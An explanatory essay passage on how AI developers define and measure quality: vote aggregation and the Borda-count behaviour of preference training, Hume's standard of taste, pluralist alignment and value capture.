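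Leaving out a part of quality can be harmful, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of the content feed, but it isn't always. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* works through a version with two equally valuable features, happiness and beauty, which share a limited budget. Maximising happiness alone always ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This is a loss for someone who started with 3 units of each, but a slight gain for someone who started with 2 of each. The best available mix is about 3.3 of each, so the proxy falls well short of it in both cases.

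### Disagreement and the choice of rule

Evidence from art and photography suggests that people disagree about quality partly for reasons other than random mistakes, which a developer could cancel out by averaging enough ratings. Chen and colleagues' personalised model, described earlier, could predict much of how one person's opinions of artworks differed from the group's, which would not be possible if those differences were random mistakes.

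In *Correct for Whom?* (2023), Goree, Khoo and Crandall asked 165 people which of two photographs they enjoyed more. The photographs' average scores from earlier raters correctly predicted between 29% and 58% of responses, depending on the person. Goree and colleagues conclude that average scores represent some people's tastes significantly better than others'. The range alone is weak evidence for this, because each percentage comes from 80 responses, and chance could produce a spread of nearly 30 points even if the scores suited everybody equally well.

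When disagreement is real, the developer has to choose a rule for combining opinions, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose raters score two recipes, X and Y:

| | 60% of raters | 40% of raters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 2 | 5.6 |
| Y | 5 | 9 | 6.6 |

X wins a majority vote because 60% of raters prefer it. Y has the higher average score because the minority's preference is much stronger. Y also wins if the goal is to protect the least satisfied rater, because its lowest score is 5 and X's is 2.

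Each rule has a reasonable defence. The majority vote gives most people what they want. The average takes account of how much people care, but it assumes that a point means the same to everybody. If the minority just like to use extreme numbers, and their real preference for Y is worth fewer than 4.5 points instead of 7, X should have the higher average. More ratings would make these figures more precise, but choosing a rule would still require a value judgement about how far a strong preference should outweigh several mild ones.

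### Preference training as a Borda count

Chatbot developers make this judgement too, often without noticing. In a Borda count, each voter ranks the options, and each option gets one point for every option ranked below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that ordinary preference training, using the Bradley–Terry formula, ranks answers in the same order as a Borda count. This holds even if the raters differ in ways the reward model can't see, such as their income or how they understood the instructions. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to learn any set of scores, so real training only approximates a Borda count.

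With two options, a Borda count is the same as a majority vote, so X wins. Now suppose the developer adds a third recipe, Z, that both groups like less than Y:

| | Rank among the 60% | Rank among the 40% | Points from 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1st | 3rd | 120 |
| Y | 2nd | 1st | 140 |
| Z | 3rd | 2nd | 40 |

Y now wins, although nobody has changed their mind and 60% still prefer X to Y. A developer can therefore change which answer scores highest just by changing which other answers are included in the comparison.

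Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely claimed to like Y least, X would come first with 120 points, followed by Z with 100 and Y with 80. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who understand the system therefore have an incentive to misreport.

Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 users in 100 prefer other content by 1 point each, and the other 20 prefer the grant information by 10. Including it would raise the average value by 1.2 points, but preference training on these two options would teach the chatbot to leave it out.

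Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no training method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, because a comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not by how much. If the 40% in the two-recipe example had given X an 8 instead of a 2, they would still have chosen Y every time, but X would have had the higher average, 8 to Y's 6.6.

A Borda count isn't necessarily a bad rule. It produces the same ranking as the average when raters differ only through random error that is similar for every answer. It also gives less weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the low-income students but would help if the minority were fanatics.

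Developers can at least find out where raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The training data mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness without labelling which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. When answers were ranked by the low end of the estimated range, the figure was 13% for the best version, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell by only 2 points. This works because a harmful but helpful answer gets high scores from one kind of judgement and low scores from the other. Ranking by the low end is still a choice, and it favours answers that nobody strongly objects to.

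### Judgement without a stated rule

A good cook can taste a sauce and know that it needs something without being able to say what a good sauce is. Hume thought the same was true of writing. He argued that even if nobody had ever worked out its general principles, some people would still be better judges of it than others. He mentions the Italian poet Ariosto, who breaks the rules of composition with improbable, badly connected stories but pleases readers through other strengths.

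Hume's view of beauty poses a problem for any system that scores by resemblance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* explains that, for Hume, knowing that a sonnet has the same form as a beautiful one is no reason to think it equally good, so someone has to read it. Critics can learn useful rules from experience, but the next poem may be an exception to any of them.

A developer can train a model on people's judgements of quality without stating a rule, which is an advantage over a written checklist. But the learned scores are least reliable for items unlike the training data, such as original works, which a reader would have to judge afresh.

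The timing of the judgement matters too. Hume warned that some showy kinds of beauty please at first but soon become tiresome, so a critic should examine an important work more than once. Most ratings that developers collect record a first impression.

People's values also develop with experience. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes taking up rock climbing and trying to move up the standard difficulty scale, which was miserable and exhausting. Climbing became restorative only after Nguyen began looking for elegant routes and trying to climb them gracefully. A survey at the start could not have recorded this preference, because it didn't exist yet.

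### Qualified judges and their critics

Hume relied on better judges to settle disagreements about taste. He held that a true critic needs good sense, a delicate perception of detail, practice, experience comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice, and that the joint verdict of such critics is the standard of taste. On this view, a developer should care more about who the raters are than how many there are. The doctors who wrote the HealthBench criteria are closer to Hume's critics than users who press a thumbs-up button.

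Hume avoids a circular definition by defining good critics through the five qualities, rather than as the people who admire the best works. But somebody still has to decide who the good critics are, by judging whether a critic's perception is delicate enough or their comparisons are the right ones.

Hume replied that these are questions of fact, which people can investigate even if they don't always agree. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap at the bottom. A developer could test raters similarly, by planting errors in answers and seeing who finds them. This would identify the raters who notice more, but it wouldn't prove that they are right about how much each error matters.

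Hume also accepted that two good critics can differ without either being at fault. He suggested that a reader might prefer the love poet Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and the historian Tacitus at fifty. Scholars dispute whether his true critics would always agree apart from such differences. If they wouldn't, a developer with a panel of excellent judges would still have to decide how to combine their scores.

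A more radical criticism is that any standard of taste expresses the norms of some group. Goree and colleagues quote the philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer, who argues that ideas of taste inevitably "absorb reigning social values", however hard people try to remove their prejudices. Hume's essay supports this criticism with its remark that the crudest painting would delight "a peasant or Indian". Software can also turn one group's preferences into a general measure of quality, as the school newspaper study and the photography contest behind the aesthetic predictor show.

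This criticism is a good reason to ask whose judgements a score reflects, but it doesn't show that all judgements are equally good. Someone who complains that a text filter rejects well-written articles is relying on an idea of good writing, so they can hardly claim that no idea of good writing is better than another.

People also agree widely about some things. For one pair of photographs in Goree and colleagues' experiment, more than 80% of participants preferred the same picture and only 5% preferred the other. Nearly everyone would rate a recipe with salt in place of sugar as bad. But agreement is more convincing when it comes from people who have little else in common, which is why Community Notes looks for approval across political groups. Hume's evidence for lasting standards was that readers in Athens, Rome, Paris and London had all admired Homer, but this is less convincing because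 these cities largely share one literary tradition.

### Pluralist alternatives

Instead of looking for one standard, a developer can try to represent several. Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways for a language model to do this. Suppose a parent asks whether a nine-year-old should walk to school alone:

| Approach | What the model would do |
|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Present all the reasonable answers |
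| Steerable pluralism | Answer from a perspective that the user or developer specifies |
| Distributional pluralism | Give each answer as often as people in a chosen population would |

The term "Overton" comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. This approach suits a parent who wants to think the question through, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. If they include too many, the model may give a fringe opinion the same standing as a well-supported one.

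Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey, but less useful for giving advice. The parent would get an answer picked more or less at random, and if a harmful opinion were common, the model would often repeat it. Sorensen and colleagues found that preference training usually moved models further from the spread of human opinion. For one version of Google's Gemma, the distance from Americans' survey answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match. The models they tested are old, but the result fits the loss of variety described in the previous section.

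*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that steerable pluralism includes personalisation. Personalisation seems to be the most natural remedy for differences in taste. If the recipe app has a record that one user loves chillies and another hates them, it doesn't need to average their opinions. But when a developer specifies a group instead of a person, the model may fall back on stereotypes.

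Personalised scores can also favour the taste a person already has. Nguyen recalls a friend who explained the pleasures of jazz. A system trained on Nguyen's earlier listening might never have recommended it. Hume would object that practice and comparison improve taste, so a beginner's preferences are a poor guide to what the beginner could come to enjoy. The critics of fixed standards can reply that "improving" someone's taste may just mean replacing it with an expert's. Nguyen's example suggests a way to tell improvement from replacement. The friend hoped that Nguyen would eventually value jazz differently from her, and Nguyen did. A recommender could similarly offer unfamiliar things without steering the user towards particular preferences.

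Later work has made pluralism easier to build, but also suggests that it is hard to verify. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several viewpoints. An earlier method combined models trained on different communities and needed another model to summarise the viewpoints. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) studied models that make decisions according to an organisation's policies. It found that in one field, models could give similarly accurate answers while differing greatly in how closely they followed the organisation's way of deciding. Checking answers alone may therefore not reveal whose values a model is applying.

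These methods still require a rule when everyone has to share one result, such as the set of images used to train a generator. Sorensen and colleagues suggest modelling each member of a chosen "jury" separately, then combining their scores with an explicit formula. One family of such formulas ranges from the plain average to a rule that considers only the least satisfied person. An explicit formula is better than an accidental Borda count because other people can see the choice and argue with it. But the developer still has to choose the jury and the formula.

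### When people adopt the metric

All these approaches assume that people's values stay independent of the score, but Nguyen argues that they often don't. In "value capture", as Nguyen calls it, a person or group starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming, encounters a simplified version of them, and lets that version take over their decisions without adapting it. For example, two people on a European holiday with one of Nguyen's relatives refused to go to the opera because it wouldn't add enough steps to their Fitbits.

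Law school rankings are a better-documented case. According to the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, applicants used to compare schools with different missions, such as academic research, corporate law or serving a local community, which made them think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. After *U.S. News & World Report* began publishing rankings, most applicants tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could. Some had practical reasons, since employers also look at rankings, but Espeland and Sauder found that a majority seemed to care about the rank itself.

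Nguyen doesn't think a better metric would solve this. Large institutions need measures that people in different places can apply in the same way, so these measures leave out whatever depends on local knowledge. In medieval England, a "hide" was the amount of land needed to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in a poor one. An acre is the same size everywhere, which makes it much easier for a distant official to administer, but it is a worse measure of what the land is worth to the people living on it. A global app's quality score has the same limitation because it also has to be uniform.

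Neth agrees that proxies distort people's values but doubts that they are always harmful overall, because people can use them to make decisions when their real values are too complicated to measure. Nguyen also accepts this trade-off. Someone who uses a step counter to get fit, and asks every few months whether it is making them feel better, has not been captured by it, because they are still willing to change the target or stop using it.

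Experts can also come to judge quality by a metric, as academics may when they judge their own papers by citation counts. A panel of Hume's critics could therefore apply a metric without realising it. Offering people a choice of scores doesn't solve the problem if they adopt one of them ready-made.

Value capture also makes a bad score harder to detect. If the recipe app's users gradually came to want whatever scores above 90, their stated preferences would match the score more closely. The score's convergent validity would appear to improve, and the developers could mistake a change in their users for evidence that the score had always been right. To notice this, the developers would need to know what users wanted before seeing any scores, or compare users with people who had never used the app.
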